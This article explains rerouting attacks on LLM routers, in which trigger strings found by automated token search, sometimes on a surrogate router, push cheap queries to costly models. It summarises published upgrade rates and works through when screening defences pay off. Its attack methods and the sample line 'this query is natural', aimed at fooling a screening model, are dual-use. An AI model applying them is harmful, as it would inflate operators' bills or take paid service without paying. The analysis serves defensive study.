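# What it costs to defend LLM routers by screening or paraphrasing every query

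## How routers save money and how a query can defeat them

A language model router is a program that reads each query to an application and chooses which of several large language models (LLMs) will answer it. Routers save money by sending easy queries to a cheap, less capable model (the weak model) and hard ones to an expensive, more capable model (the strong model). Because the choice depends on the wording of the query, whoever writes the query can influence it. A user who adds the right short string of text can make the router rate a simple question as hard, and the operator then pays for the strong model. Researchers have done this to open-source routers and to several commercial ones.

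Two obvious defences are to have a second language model screen every query for signs of tampering, or to have it rewrite every query before the router reads it. Both add a model call for every query, including legitimate ones, and the cost of those calls reduces the savings that the router was meant to produce.

### Prices, scores and thresholds

Providers charge for language models by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. They charge more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which the customer sends. *ChatGPT Models Explained* (Leviim, 2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of the GPT-6 family, at $0.10 and $0.50. A 600-token query with a 400-token answer therefore costs about 2.1 cents on Astra and about 0.026 cents on Luna, a ratio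 of 80 to 1.

Write c_s and c_w for the cost of a query on the strong and the weak model, and p for the share of ordinary queries that the router sends to the strong one. Leaving out the router's own small cost, the average query costs

p·c_s + (1 − p)·c_w.

At the prices above, a router that sends half its traffic to Astra cuts the bill roughly in half, and one that sends 5% there cuts it to about a sixteenth. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) calculates that, at a hypothetical price ratio of 25, the saving is 11.4-fold when 5% of queries go to the strong model and 16.9-fold when 2% do. But hard queries tend to be longer, which reduces the saving. The paper shows that if each query sent to the strong model uses a hundred times as many tokens as each of the others, the 16.9-fold saving shrinks to 1.46-fold.

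To decide well, a router would have to know in advance how much better the strong model's answer is going to be. In the derivation that Elbakoury and colleagues give, the cheapest policy for a given average quality sends a query to the strong model when

(q_s − q_w) / (c_s − c_w) ≥ 1/λ,

where q_s and q_w are the expected quality of the two answers and λ is the value the operator puts on a unit of quality. Put in words, the operator buys the upgrades that deliver the most quality per dollar. No router can observe that ratio before the models have answered. It computes a score from the text of the query and uses the score as a stand-in. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, write the resulting rule as a function S and a routing threshold τ: if S(x) is below τ, query x goes to the weak model, and otherwise it goes to the strong one.

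Routers can compute the score in quite different ways. RouteLLM, an open-source project that Isaac Ong and colleagues released in 2024, offers four versions, all trained on people's judgements of which of two models had answered a query better. One version, similarity-weighted ranking, weights past queries by how closely they resemble the new one. Another, matrix factorisation, learns a numerical profile for each model and each query and combines them to predict performance. A third uses a classifier built on BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict whether the weak model's answer would be preferred. The last uses a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters to grade the query's difficulty from 1 to 5.

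The threshold τ controls spending by setting the share of queries that go to the strong model. To calibrate it, an operator scores a sample of ordinary queries and sets τ so that the chosen share p scores above it. The calibration holds only for traffic that resembles the sample. Shafran and colleagues took a threshold meant to send half of queries to the strong model, calibrated on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with two models and vote for the better answer. When they applied it to exam questions and school mathematics, about 98% of the queries went to the strong model. Nobody had tampered with these queries, but they scored differently from the sample. Calibration sets an average over expected traffic and does not limit any single query.

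A correct threshold does not guarantee a useful router either. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine traffic in which the weak model is right 90% of the time and the strong model 99%, and nothing in a query shows whether the weak model will get it wrong. To reach 98% accuracy, the operator must send 88.9% of the traffic, chosen more or less at random, to the strong model. If the strong model costs 25 times as much as the weak one, the router cuts spending by a factor of only 1.12. Larger savings depend on the score's ability to separate easy queries from hard ones, which is also what an attacker targets.

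### Cascades

A cascade sends every query to the cheap model first, checks the answer, and moves to a more expensive model only if the answer fails. The best-known early example is FrugalGPT, which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou introduced in 2023. A two-model cascade costs c_w on every query plus c_s on the share of queries whose answers fail the check, so it costs less than calling the strong model directly only if the check accepts more than c_w/c_s of the weak model's answers. With a price ratio of 25, that threshold is only 4%.

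The quality of the check matters much more. Elbakoury and colleagues consider two models that are each right half the time, independently of one another. Any router that picks between them in advance without telling queries apart stays at 50%. A cascade with a perfect check reaches 75%, because the second model tries every query the first one got wrong. With a poor check, costs can look low even though many answers are wrong. For example, a program that only confirms that an invoice total is a number will accept wrong totals.

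A router evaluates the query, but a cascade evaluates the weak model's answer, so an attacker would need more than text that makes a question look hard. The text would have to spoil that answer or mislead the check. Shafran and colleagues mention cascades but attacked only routers that decide before any model answers, and the results below apply to those routers.

### Where routers run in late 2026

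Elbakoury and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that most production systems still send every request to one fixed model, though they give no count. Developers who do use routing mostly get it as a service. *Route to Rome Attack* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists four commercial platforms that route queries among models: OpenRouter, Switchpoint, NotDiamond and a router in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Coding tools also offer routing. GitHub Copilot can now choose a model on every plan, based on the complexity of the request and which models are available at that moment, according to GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026). The candidates include Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5.

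ChatGPT was for a while the most prominent router, but OpenAI has since removed most of the routing. OpenAI introduced automatic switching with GPT-5 in August 2025 and then added manual modes, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* describes. Free users and subscribers to Go, the budget plan, lost automatic switching while GPT-5.2 was current; Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default* quotes the notice. Plus and Pro subscribers lost it on September 14, 2026, according to Leviim, and now have to select more thinking themselves when they want it for a hard question.

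The Business plan still has some automatic switching, through a setting that lets the fast mode add thinking on its own, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. But when GPT-6 is selected, GPT-6 Sol runs at every thinking level, so the switch changes how long the model works on a query, not which model receives it. The model now depends mainly on the subscription. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) assign GPT-6 Sol to the paid plans and the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna to Free and Go, so a free user can't reach Sol by rewording a question.

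### The rerouting attack

A rerouting attack changes a query so that the router picks the model the attacker wants, which is the strong one in the cases that matter for cost. The added text is the trigger, which Shafran and colleagues call a confounder gadget. Unlike a jailbreak, which tries to get forbidden output from a model, a rerouting attack targets the router rather than the models, and the attacker often wants an ordinary answer from the more expensive model.

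One of the two motives for attacking a router is to sabotage the operator by inflating its bill. An attacker with this motive does not care what the answers contain and does not need a trigger, since a stream of difficult questions will also go to the strong model. A defence that looks for tampering won't detect these questions, because they contain none.

The other motive is arbitrage, getting the strong model's answers for less than they cost. Suppose an application charges users 1 cent per query because it expects its router to send most queries to a weak model. The strong model costs 2.1 cents per query. If a user's trigger always sends queries to the strong model, the operator loses 1.1 cents on each one, before any other expense. This attacker does care about the answers, so the trigger must not confuse the strong model.

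The attacker needs to control only part of the prompt, which any chatbot or writing assistant lets its users do. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the router's code and parameters. In the black-box setting, the attacker has neither and prepares the trigger on a surrogate router, hoping it will work on the target router too.

Shafran and colleagues tried several instructions telling the router that a query is complex, but these did not work well. They instead found their triggers through an automatic search, in which a program makes small changes to a string of tokens, has the router score each version, and keeps the one with the highest score. They ran the search on the trigger alone, but the resulting trigger still raised the scores of queries it was added to. For many queries, the combination scored lower than the trigger alone but higher than the query alone, which was usually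 enough to cross the threshold. A search took between 6 and 31 minutes on one graphics processor, depending on the router. Since one trigger works for any number of queries, the search adds almost nothing to the attacker's cost per query.

### Results on open-source routers

Shafran and colleagues published the first full study of the attack in January 2025. They attacked the four RouteLLM routers, each calibrated to send half the queries to the strong model. Their test queries came from three standard benchmarks: MT-Bench (open-ended questions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics). They made ten triggers for each router and put each one in front of every test query. Their main measure is the upgrade rate, the share of queries normally sent to the weak model that go to the strong one when a trigger is added. In the white-box setting,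 the average rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Router | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 100 | 90 | 98 |
| Matrix factorisation | 100 | 78 | 100 |
| BERT classifier | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LLM grading difficulty | 73 | 95 | 94 |

The trigger moved no query from the strong model to the weak one, so an attacker could add it to every query without first guessing where each would have gone. The attack did worst against the LLM grader on MT-Bench, where it still raised the share of all queries reaching the strong model from 57% to 88%.

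The triggers did little harm to the answers. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 44–50% to 63–67% because the strong model was much better at mathematics than the weak one. On MT-Bench and MMLU, the two models were about equally good, and most scores barely changed. Occasionally a model remarked on a jumble of characters in the question, but it answered anyway. Shafran and colleagues' explanation is that developers build language models to cope with noisy text, while the routers lack that robustness.

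The models in these tests were small. To save money, the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B as the strong model, which is no larger than the Llama model inside one of the routers. This does not affect the upgrade rates, because the scores and thresholds did not depend on which pair of models the router chose between, but it does understate what an arbitrageur stands to gain. In a smaller run with GPT-4 as the strong model, GSM8K accuracy rose from 62–68% to 85–90%.

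Black-box attacks were less reliable. When Shafran and colleagues tailored a trigger to each query on one router and tried it on another, the upgrade rate ranged from 11% to 100%, depending on the pair of routers and the benchmark. An attacker who tailors triggers on the wrong surrogate router may therefore get few queries upgraded.

### Results on commercial routers

In late 2024, the same researchers tested the 40 triggers from the open-source routers on commercial services, using the 72 MT-Bench queries. These were black-box attacks, meaning the researchers could not see how the systems worked internally, and the results differed sharply.

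They set up Unify to choose between GPT-4o and the cheaper Mixtral 8x7B, with weights that sent 49% of unmodified queries to GPT-4o. The triggers had upgrade rates of 79% to 91%, and the bill for the 72 queries rose from $0.13 to about $0.22, a factor of 1.7.

Before the attack, OpenRouter was much thriftier, sending 96% of the queries to Llama-3-70b and 4% to GPT-4o. Most of the triggers had no effect on it, but 9 of the 40 moved every query to GPT-4o, raising the bill more than eightfold, from $0.03 to $0.25. Shafran and colleagues could not explain this all-or-nothing pattern because OpenRouter did not document how its router worked. The pattern still helps an attacker, who needs only a few trials to find a trigger that works on every query.

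NotDiamond resisted better, with upgrade rates of 15% to 21%. It already sent 82% of unmodified queries to GPT-4o, which left fewer to upgrade, but that does not seem to fully explain its resistance. When the strong model was OpenAI's o1-mini instead, NotDiamond sent it only 54% of unmodified queries, yet the upgrade rate was lower still, at 13% to 16%, and 3% to 6% of queries moved from strong to weak. The researchers excluded a fourth service, Martian, because it appeared to ignore the list of models it received.

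The formula for the average cost explains why the same kind of attack multiplied one bill by 1.7 and another by more than eight. If a trigger moves all traffic to the strong model, the average cost rises from p·c_s + (1 − p)·c_w to c_s, the same factor by which routing had reduced it. The bill can therefore at most double for a router that sends half its queries to the strong model, but it can grow far more for one that sends only 4% there, because that router was saving more. This worst case assumes that every query carries a trigger, which the break-even calculation for a defence cannot take for granted.

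### An attack that needs only the router's choices

For an attacker, the weak point in the first study is the surrogate. Tang and colleagues addressed it in a paper that appeared in April 2026 and was published that July in the proceedings of ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference. All their attacker knows about the router is which model it picks for each query. Commercial services tend to disclose this because customers want to know what they are paying for.

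The attacker sends the target router 120 ordinary queries, which cost $0.98 on OpenRouter, and records its choices. The attacker then uses these records to train a surrogate, which blends several open-source routers with a small new one, until its choices resemble the target's. When the target was itself one of the open-source routers, the researchers left it out of the blend. A search on the surrogate then produces a trigger of at most 30 tokens, which the attacker adds to the end of a query. Against the BERT router, the attack's success rose from 0.58 with 80 recorded choices to 0.87 with 120. For most routers, recording more than 120 choices improved it little.

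Their success measure is not the upgrade rate. It is the share of all queries that end up at a strong model, so it has to be read against the share without any trigger. Averaged over six sets of questions, three of which played no part in preparing the trigger, the shares were these:

| Router | No trigger | Trigger by the method of Shafran and colleagues | Trigger by Route to Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
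| RouteLLM, BERT classifier | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| GraphRouter | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| RouterDC | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| P2L | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| OpenRouter | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.74 |

On the BERT router, the rise from 0.40 to 0.89 corresponds to an upgrade rate of about 82% if no query moved the other way. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method. Tang and colleagues put all triggers at the end of the query, but Shafran and colleagues designed theirs for the front and had found that they work less well at the end. The older triggers also came from a single source router and were not adjusted to the target router.

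P2L was the most resistant router. It uses a language model with 7 billion parameters to predict how models would rank on a leaderboard for each query. The optimised trigger raised the share of queries it sent to the strong model by only 0.07, and the plain sentence "Let's think step by step" raised it just as much. This does not establish that a larger language model makes a router more resistant, because P2L is only one router and the LLM grader was not always the most resistant RouteLLM router in the 2025 black-box tests.

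On OpenRouter, whose pool by then included GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, the attack raised the strong-model share for MMLU questions from 0.12 to 0.89. The starting figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.17 over repeated runs, but the figure under attack hardly varied. The attack had a smaller effect on other questions. The share rose from 0 to 0.31 for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and from 0.57 to 0.61 for ArenaHard, a set of difficult queries, where the change was well within the noise.

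The average price per million tokens on OpenRouter rose by a factor of 2.7 for MMLU and 2.9 for RouterArena, a benchmark made for testing routers. The bill per query can rise faster or slower than the price because the strong models may write longer or shorter answers. On RouterArena the average answer grew from 356 to 740 tokens, so the bill rose by a factor of more than 2.9, while on SimpleQA the answers shrank by half.

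Tang and colleagues also tried the attack on GPT-5 in ChatGPT's Auto mode. Because Auto mode did not reveal its choices, they asked it 50 questions with and without a trigger prepared on OpenRouter and looked for indirect signs of a switch. A language model acting as judge preferred the answers to the triggered questions in 32 of the 50 cases (64%), a margin that chance alone would produce about one time in fifteen. Better evidence comes from a classifier they had trained to recognise the style of GPT-5's Thinking mode. Its average score was 0.87 on known Thinking answers and 0.23 on known fast ones. The test answers averaged 0.41 without the trigger and 0.69 with it. If each set was a simple mixture of the two kinds, the share of Thinking answers rose from about 28% to about 72%.

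The trigger from OpenRouter contains readable words that resemble an instruction, and those words may have contributed to the result by changing the style of the answers, independently of the router. The researchers checked that triggers leave answers intact on 30 mathematics questions with a fixed GPT-4 model, but they used triggers from two RouteLLM routers, not the one they sent to GPT-5. According to Leviim's list, OpenAI retired the original GPT-5 models, the target of the attack, from ChatGPT in February 2026.

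The only defence in the paper, inserting spaces into the trigger to break up its tokens, is very cheap. Across three routers and two sets of questions, its largest effect was to reduce the share of queries that GraphRouter sent to a strong model from 0.83 to 0.73. RouterDC still sent every query to a strong model, and on one set of questions the BERT router sent slightly more than before. Tang and colleagues did not test their triggers against a screening model or against paraphrasing.

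## How much a defence can cost before it cancels the savings

Shafran and colleagues argue that a defence costing about as much per query as the strong model defeats the purpose of routing, because the operator could send every query to the strong model for the same money. A cheaper defence is worth buying only if it is also better than leaving the router undefended and accepting the attacks, which is usually a harder test to meet.

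### The cost model

Let r be the router's own cost per query and d the defence's. Let a be the share of traffic that carries a trigger, u the upgrade rate, and t the share of attacks the defence catches. As before, p is the share of ordinary queries that go to the strong model, and c_s and c_w are the costs of the strong and weak models.

Sending everything to the strong model costs c_s per query. An undefended router costs

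p·c_s + (1 − p)·c_w + r + a·u·(1 − p)·(c_s − c_w).

The last term is the loss to attackers. A trigger costs the operator money only on the share 1 − p of queries that would otherwise have gone to the weak model. It moves a fraction u of these to the strong model, and each query moved costs an extra c_s − c_w. A defence adds a cost of d but reduces the loss to attackers to (1 − t) times the last term, assuming it sends each caught query wherever it would have gone without its trigger.

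Comparing the defended router with the strong model alone gives what can be called the routing test. Routing still saves money only if

d < (1 − p)(c_s − c_w) − r − a·(1 − t)·u·(1 − p)(c_s − c_w).

Comparing the defended router with the undefended one gives the defence test. The defence saves money only if

d < a·t·u·(1 − p)(c_s − c_w).

The router's own cost drops out of the defence test because the operator pays it either way.

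Under the routing test, a defence can cost nearly as much as routing saves, (1 − p)(c_s − c_w). Under the defence test, it can cost only as much as the part of that saving it recovers from attackers. If 1% of queries carry a trigger, attackers can destroy at most 1% of the saving, so a defence can recover at most 1%. The first limit minus the second is (1 − p)(c_s − c_w)(1 − a·u) − r, which is what an undefended router still saves under attack. The defence test is therefore stricter whenever that amount is positive.

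The router's cost r is small. Elbakoury and colleagues cite a RouteLLM measurement in which the most expensive router cost at most about 0.4% as much as generating an answer with GPT-4. A second full model call costs much more, and the same paper gives two examples of how it affects the savings.

Elbakoury and colleagues ran a cascade on 1,319 school mathematics questions. GPT-6 Luna answered first, a separate Luna call rated its confidence in each answer, and GPT-6.1 Sol took over when confidence was low. The cascade was about as accurate as Sol alone and 2.19 times cheaper. Without the cost of the confidence calls, it would have appeared 2.70 times cheaper, so checking used up about 14% of the saving. In a hypothetical workload that would cost $30,000 a month on the strongest model, a cascade with very cheap automatic checks costs $3,066. If a mid-priced model does the checking instead,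 at $0.006 a check, the bill rises to $16,200, which removes about half of the saving.

Both systems would pass the routing test, but the test is easy to pass and doesn't account for quality. The weak model's answers may be worse than the strong model's, and an operator who has accepted somewhat worse answers for a lower bill will want to keep more than a trivial part of the saving.

### The Unify figures

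The experiment on Unify provides real bills for both tests. The 72 queries cost $0.13 without triggers and about $0.22 with them, so the attack added about $0.09, or $0.00125 per query. The bills are rounded to the cent, so the true increase could be about 10% higher or lower.

Shafran and colleagues did not report what the 72 queries would have cost on GPT-4o alone, but the upgrade rates allow an estimate. On average, the triggers moved 87% of the weak model's queries to GPT-4o. If that added $0.00125 per query, moving all of them would have added about $0.0014. That is the saving from routing and, leaving out Unify's own charges, also the most a defence can cost per query in the routing test.

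The limit in the defence test depends on how common attacks are. If 1% of queries carry a trigger and the defence catches them all, it can cost at most 1% of $0.00125, or $0.0000125 per query ($12.50 per million queries). This is less than a hundredth of the limit in the routing test. At the price Shafran and colleagues quote for GPT-4o mini, a cheap model of the time, it would have bought 83 input tokens per query and no output.

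A defence that costs a tenth as much as GPT-4o, or about $0.0003 per query, would leave more than three quarters of the routing saving in place, so it looks affordable by Shafran and colleagues' principle. But it would reduce the operator's bill only if about a quarter of all traffic were adversarial.

Routers that save more can justify spending more on defence. Under the defence test, a defence can add at most a fraction a·t·u·(R − 1) of the ordinary bill, where R is the factor by which routing cuts the bill. Unify cut the bill by a factor of about 1.8, so at a 1% attack share a perfect defence could add 0.7%. OpenRouter, which sent only 4% of the queries to GPT-4o, cut it by a factor of about 8, so a perfect defence against the triggers that worked there could add about 7%.

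### The same tests at late-2026 prices

In this example, GPT-6.2 Astra is the strong model, GPT-6.2 Sol is the weak model, and GPT-6 Luna is a small model that screens each query. Astra and Luna have the same prices as before, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A query with 600 input tokens and 400 output tokens costs 0.52 cents on Sol and 2.08 cents on Astra. A router that sends half the traffic to each saves $7,800 per million queries compared with using Astra for everything.

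If the screening model reads each query with 100 tokens of instructions and writes a 10-token verdict, screening on Luna costs $75 per million queries, which easily passes the routing test. The defence test here assumes the same 87% upgrade rate as on Unify. If 1% of traffic is adversarial, attackers cost the operator $68 per million queries, so even a perfect screen on Luna loses $7 per million. It breaks even when 1.1% of traffic is adversarial.

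Screening with Sol costs $1,500 per million queries and breaks even when 22% of queries are attacks. Screening with Astra costs $6,000 per million and breaks even at 88%. Astra would still pass the routing test, since $6,000 is less than $7,800, but hardly any operator faces such a high share of attacks.

The result also depends on which models the router chooses between and how often it picks the strong one. The table uses the same Luna screen, perfect detection and 87% upgrade rate. Dollar amounts are per million queries.

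| Strong and weak model | Share sent to strong model | Saving from routing | Loss if 1% of traffic is adversarial | Attack share at which the screen breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra and Sol | 50% | $7,800 | $68 | 1.1% |
| Astra and Luna | 50% | $10,270 | $89 | 0.8% |
| Astra and Luna | 5% | $19,513 | $170 | 0.4% |
| Sol and Luna | 50% | $2,470 | $21 | 3.5% |

A screen that catches half the attacks breaks even only if attacks make up twice as large a share of queries. The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's models as to OpenAI's, because Anthropic's *Pricing* has identical rates for Claude Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and recommends Haiku for classification and routing.

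In late 2024, the defence test with Unify allowed almost no spending on a defence, whereas a small model now comes close to the limit. Whether screening is now practical depends on how many tokens the screen uses. OpenAI notes that higher reasoning effort can increase the number of tokens, although the price per token stays the same. If Luna writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, the screen costs $325 per million queries and breaks even at an attack share of 4.8% with Astra and Sol.

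Long inputs also make screening less worthwhile, because the screening model has to read everything the user sends, while much of the saving from routing comes from output tokens. When a user attaches a 90,000-token document and gets a 400-token answer, the break-even share with Astra and Sol is nearly 4%. Anthropic charges five times as much for Haiku once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, which raises the share to about 19% for those prompts.

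An operator with a million queries a month loses $68 a month to attackers when 1% of traffic is adversarial, and $679 when 10% is. The smaller sum would not pay for an hour of an engineer's time to set up the screen. Only a very large operator, or one under heavy attack, has a financial reason to build an elaborate defence.

### How common attacks would be

The least certain number in the model is a. Shafran and colleagues measured how triggers affect a router but not how many people would use them, so a rate of 1% is only an illustration.

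The share may well grow if nobody stops the attacks. A trigger gives its user better answers at no extra charge, and because one trigger works for most queries, a person who finds one can post it for others to copy without any technical skill. Elbakoury and colleagues say a router's likely attackers include paying customers who want the strongest model's answers at the small model's price. These customers have no wish to harm the operator, and a free upgrade may tempt many people who would never take part in sabotage.

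On the other hand, many users don't know or care which model answers them, and a trigger does little for someone whose questions the weak model already handles well. Users with hard questions also gain less than it seems, because the router would have sent many of those questions to the strong model anyway. The loss per attack from these users is smaller than the formula implies, because their p is higher than average.

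The adversarial share, a, is also a share of queries, not accounts. If one account in a thousand runs an automated program that sends a hundred times as many queries as an ordinary account, with a trigger in each, then 9% of the traffic is adversarial. An attacker whose queries are ten times as long as everyone else's does about ten times the damage per query, so the operator should weight a by cost.

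An operator can't easily estimate the attack share from the bill. If half the ordinary traffic goes to Astra, an attack share of 1% raises Astra's share from 50% to 50.4%. Ordinary changes in what people ask about will hide a rise that small, as the calibration problem with exam questions showed on a much larger scale.

Measuring attacks after installing a defence can mislead in the opposite direction, because a defence that works may discourage people from trying. Let a₀ be the attack share without the defence and a₁ the share with it. The defence test then becomes

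d < [a₀ − (1 − t)·a₁]·u·(1 − p)(c_s − c_w).

Suppose a defence catches half of all attacks, and attacks fall from 4% to 1% of queries because many attackers give up. Attacks that get through then fall from 4% of queries to 0.5%, a reduction of 3.5 percentage points. An operator who looked only at current traffic would count just the attacks being caught, 1% × ½ = 0.5%, and undervalue the defence by a factor of seven. An operator deciding whether to remove a defence therefore needs to guess how many attackers would come back.

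Deterrence strengthens the case for a visible defence, but such a defence deters ordinary users more than saboteurs. A saboteur who finds that triggers no longer work can switch to difficult questions, in which case the formula would overstate how much the defence recovers.

### What happens to a caught query

So far, the defence has sent each caught query wherever it would have gone without its trigger. Shafran and colleagues mention that a filter could more simply reject flagged queries or send them all to the weak model. Both options save more money per caught attack.

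On the Unify figures, an undefended query with a trigger costs about $0.0031 on average. Rejecting it saves the whole amount, and sending it to the weak model saves about $0.0026. Restoring the original route saves only $0.00125, because about half of the queries belong on the strong model anyway. If 1% of traffic is adversarial and detection is perfect, a defence breaks even at $31 per million queries if it rejects the queries it detects, $26 if it sends them all to the weak model, and $12.50 if it restores the original route. All three limits are tiny compared with the routing saving of about $1,400.

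Part of the gain from rejecting queries may disappear, because a user who wants an answer will probably resend the query without the trigger, and the operator then pays the ordinary average of $0.0018 for it. That brings the net saving back to $0.00125, or slightly less if the operator also has to screen the second attempt. Rejection also loses revenue if the application charges by the query. It works best against saboteurs, who don't need an answer.

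Flagging harmless queries by mistake lowers all of these limits, but the bill alone does not show this. A filter that wrongly sends difficult questions to the weak model will appear to save money while users get worse answers.

### Delay

A defence also adds delay. The screening model must finish before the router dispatches the query, unless the operator starts the answer in parallel and risks paying for a partial answer that it then discards. Rewriting must always finish first, because the router and the answering model both need the rewritten text. Elbakoury and colleagues give no figure for the delay that routing and checking add, and advise operators to measure it on their own systems.

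We can estimate the price of delay from what customers pay to avoid it. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 that produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second for twice the standard price. Suppose the standard speed is 50 tokens per second. A 400-token answer then takes 8 seconds in standard mode and 3.2 seconds in fast mode. The customer pays an extra 2.08 cents to save 4.8 seconds, or about 0.43 cents per second.

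At that rate, a 0.3-second screening delay on each query costs about $1,300 per million queries, some 17 times the price of the tokens from Luna. This raises the break-even attack share with Astra and Sol from 1.1% to about 20%. Few users of an ordinary chatbot would pay so much for speed, and for a report that runs overnight the delay doesn't matter. But for an application whose users notice every pause, such as a voice assistant, the delay can easily matter more than the token bill.

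### Falling prices

Language models are getting cheaper quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the price of matching GPT-4's performance on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. This does not necessarily mean that a second model call will soon cost too little to matter.

A uniform fall in prices doesn't affect whether a defence cancels the savings, because the savings shrink in the same proportion. If every price drops to a tenth, d and c_s − c_w both drop to a tenth, and both tests give the same results as before. The results can change if the price of the screening model changes relative to the price gap between the strong and weak models.

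Prices have fallen at very uneven rates. Across the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, the price of reaching a given level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold for another.

OpenAI's price changes in the summer of 2026 show how price ratios can move the break-even point in either direction. GPT-5.6 came in three versions, Sol (the most powerful), Terra and Luna (the smallest). Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that on July 30 OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20% and left Sol's unchanged. Three weeks later, a promotion reduced Sol's price too, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. The table applies the defence test to a router that sends half its traffic to Sol and half to Terra,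 with a perfect Luna screen and the same token counts and upgrade rate as above. Prices are per million input and output tokens.

| Period in 2026 | Sol (strong) | Terra (weak) | Luna (screen) | Attack share at which the screen breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 30 | $5 / $30 | $2.50 / $15 | $1 / $6 | 23% |
| From July 30 | $5 / $30 | $2 / $12 | $0.20 / $1.20 | 3.9% |
| From August 21 | $4 / $20 | $2 / $12 | $0.20 / $1.20 | 7.9% |

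The July cuts made screening far more attractive because the screen became five times cheaper while the price gap between Sol and Terra widened. The August cut to Sol's price lowered the operator's bill but undid part of this advantage. It halved the gap, so each upgrade that the screen prevented saved half as much, and the break-even attack share doubled.

Prices can also rise. Gemini 4 Argon's price doubled from $2 and $10 to $4 and $20 on December 1, the day after a promotion ended, according to Google Cloud. In a router that uses Argon as the weak model below Astra, the increase narrows the price gap and raises the break-even attack share for a Luna screen from 1.1% to 1.7%. If Argon is instead the strong model above Luna, the gap widens and the share falls from 3.5% to 1.7%.

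Published prices per token can give the wrong cost ratio between models in long conversations. Anthropic charges less for text that a model has recently processed and cached. New input costs four times as much on Fable 5.2 as on Sonnet 5.5, but cached input costs only twice as much, at $0.20 and $0.10 per million tokens. If most of the input is cached, an operator who relies on the fourfold ratio will overestimate what routing saves and what a defence is worth.

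Some costs of a defence do not fall with token prices. Users value their time just as much, and engineers still have to build the defence, adjust it and deal with complaints about blocked queries. If all token prices fell by another factor of ten, the attackers in the Astra and Sol example would cost $6.80 per million queries instead of $68. This would weaken the case for a defence, unless lower prices also led people to send many more queries.

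## Screening every query with a second language model

An oracle-LLM filter is a capable language model that the operator uses to check whether each query looks adversarial. Shafran and colleagues discuss it as a way to catch triggers that pass simple statistical checks but still read as unnatural.

### How the filter works

The operator writes an instruction describing what to look for. For each query, the application sends the screening model this instruction and the query, with the query marked off so that the model classifies it instead of answering it. The separation matters because an attacker can add a sentence such as "this query is natural" to the query. One policy in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a test conducted with Nvidia, prohibits the model from following any instructions inside the user's message.

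The screening model answers with either a yes or no, or a confidence between 0 and 1 that the operator compares with a threshold. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* describes a ready-made check of this kind for detecting attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. It recommends starting with a threshold of 0.7 and raising it to 0.8 or 0.9 if the check flags too many harmless messages.

Queries that pass go on to the router. The operator can reject the others or send them to the weak model. An attacker whose query is rejected learns that the trigger failed and can keep changing it until it gets through. Sending the query to the weak model reveals less, unless the service discloses which model answered, as commercial routers tend to do.

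### What a verdict costs

The cost of screening one query is

d = (n_q + n_i)·P_in + n_v·P_out,

where n_q, n_i and n_v are the numbers of tokens in the query, the instruction and the verdict, and P_in and P_out are the screening model's prices per input and output token. If the model reasons before it answers, the reasoning counts towards n_v.

In the earlier example, screening 600-token queries with a 100-token instruction cost $75 per million queries on GPT-6 Luna, and the queries themselves accounted for $60 of that. Many chatbot questions are much shorter, so the table shows the cost per million queries when each query has only 50 tokens. The last column assumes 400-token answers, a router that splits traffic evenly between GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, perfect detection and the usual 87% upgrade rate.

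| Instruction and output | Query | Instruction | Output | Total | Break-even attack share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, 10-token verdict | $5 | $10 | $5 | $20 | 0.4% |
| 500 tokens, 10-token verdict | $5 | $50 | $5 | $60 | 1.1% |
| 500 tokens, 500 tokens of reasoning and a 10-token verdict | $5 | $50 | $255 | $310 | 5.8% |
| 10,000 tokens, 10-token verdict | $5 | $1,000 | $5 | $1,010 | 19% |

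Screening models often need instructions of these lengths. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announces two open models that reason about whether a text breaks an operator's written policy. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a guide to using them, recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens and says policies of about 10,000 tokens still give reasonable results. A question about tampering needs less text than a full content policy, but definitions and examples of triggers quickly lengthen it.

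Short answers raise the break-even attack share because the router saves less money on them. If the answer also has only 50 tokens, the $60 screen breaks even at an attack share of 7.7% and the reasoning screen at 40%.

One way to cut the bill is to have the provider cache the instruction, which is the same for every query. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input on Luna, which would reduce the cost of screening with the 10,000-token policy from $1,010 to about $110. But providers usually cache only prompts above a minimum length, so the shorter instructions may not qualify.

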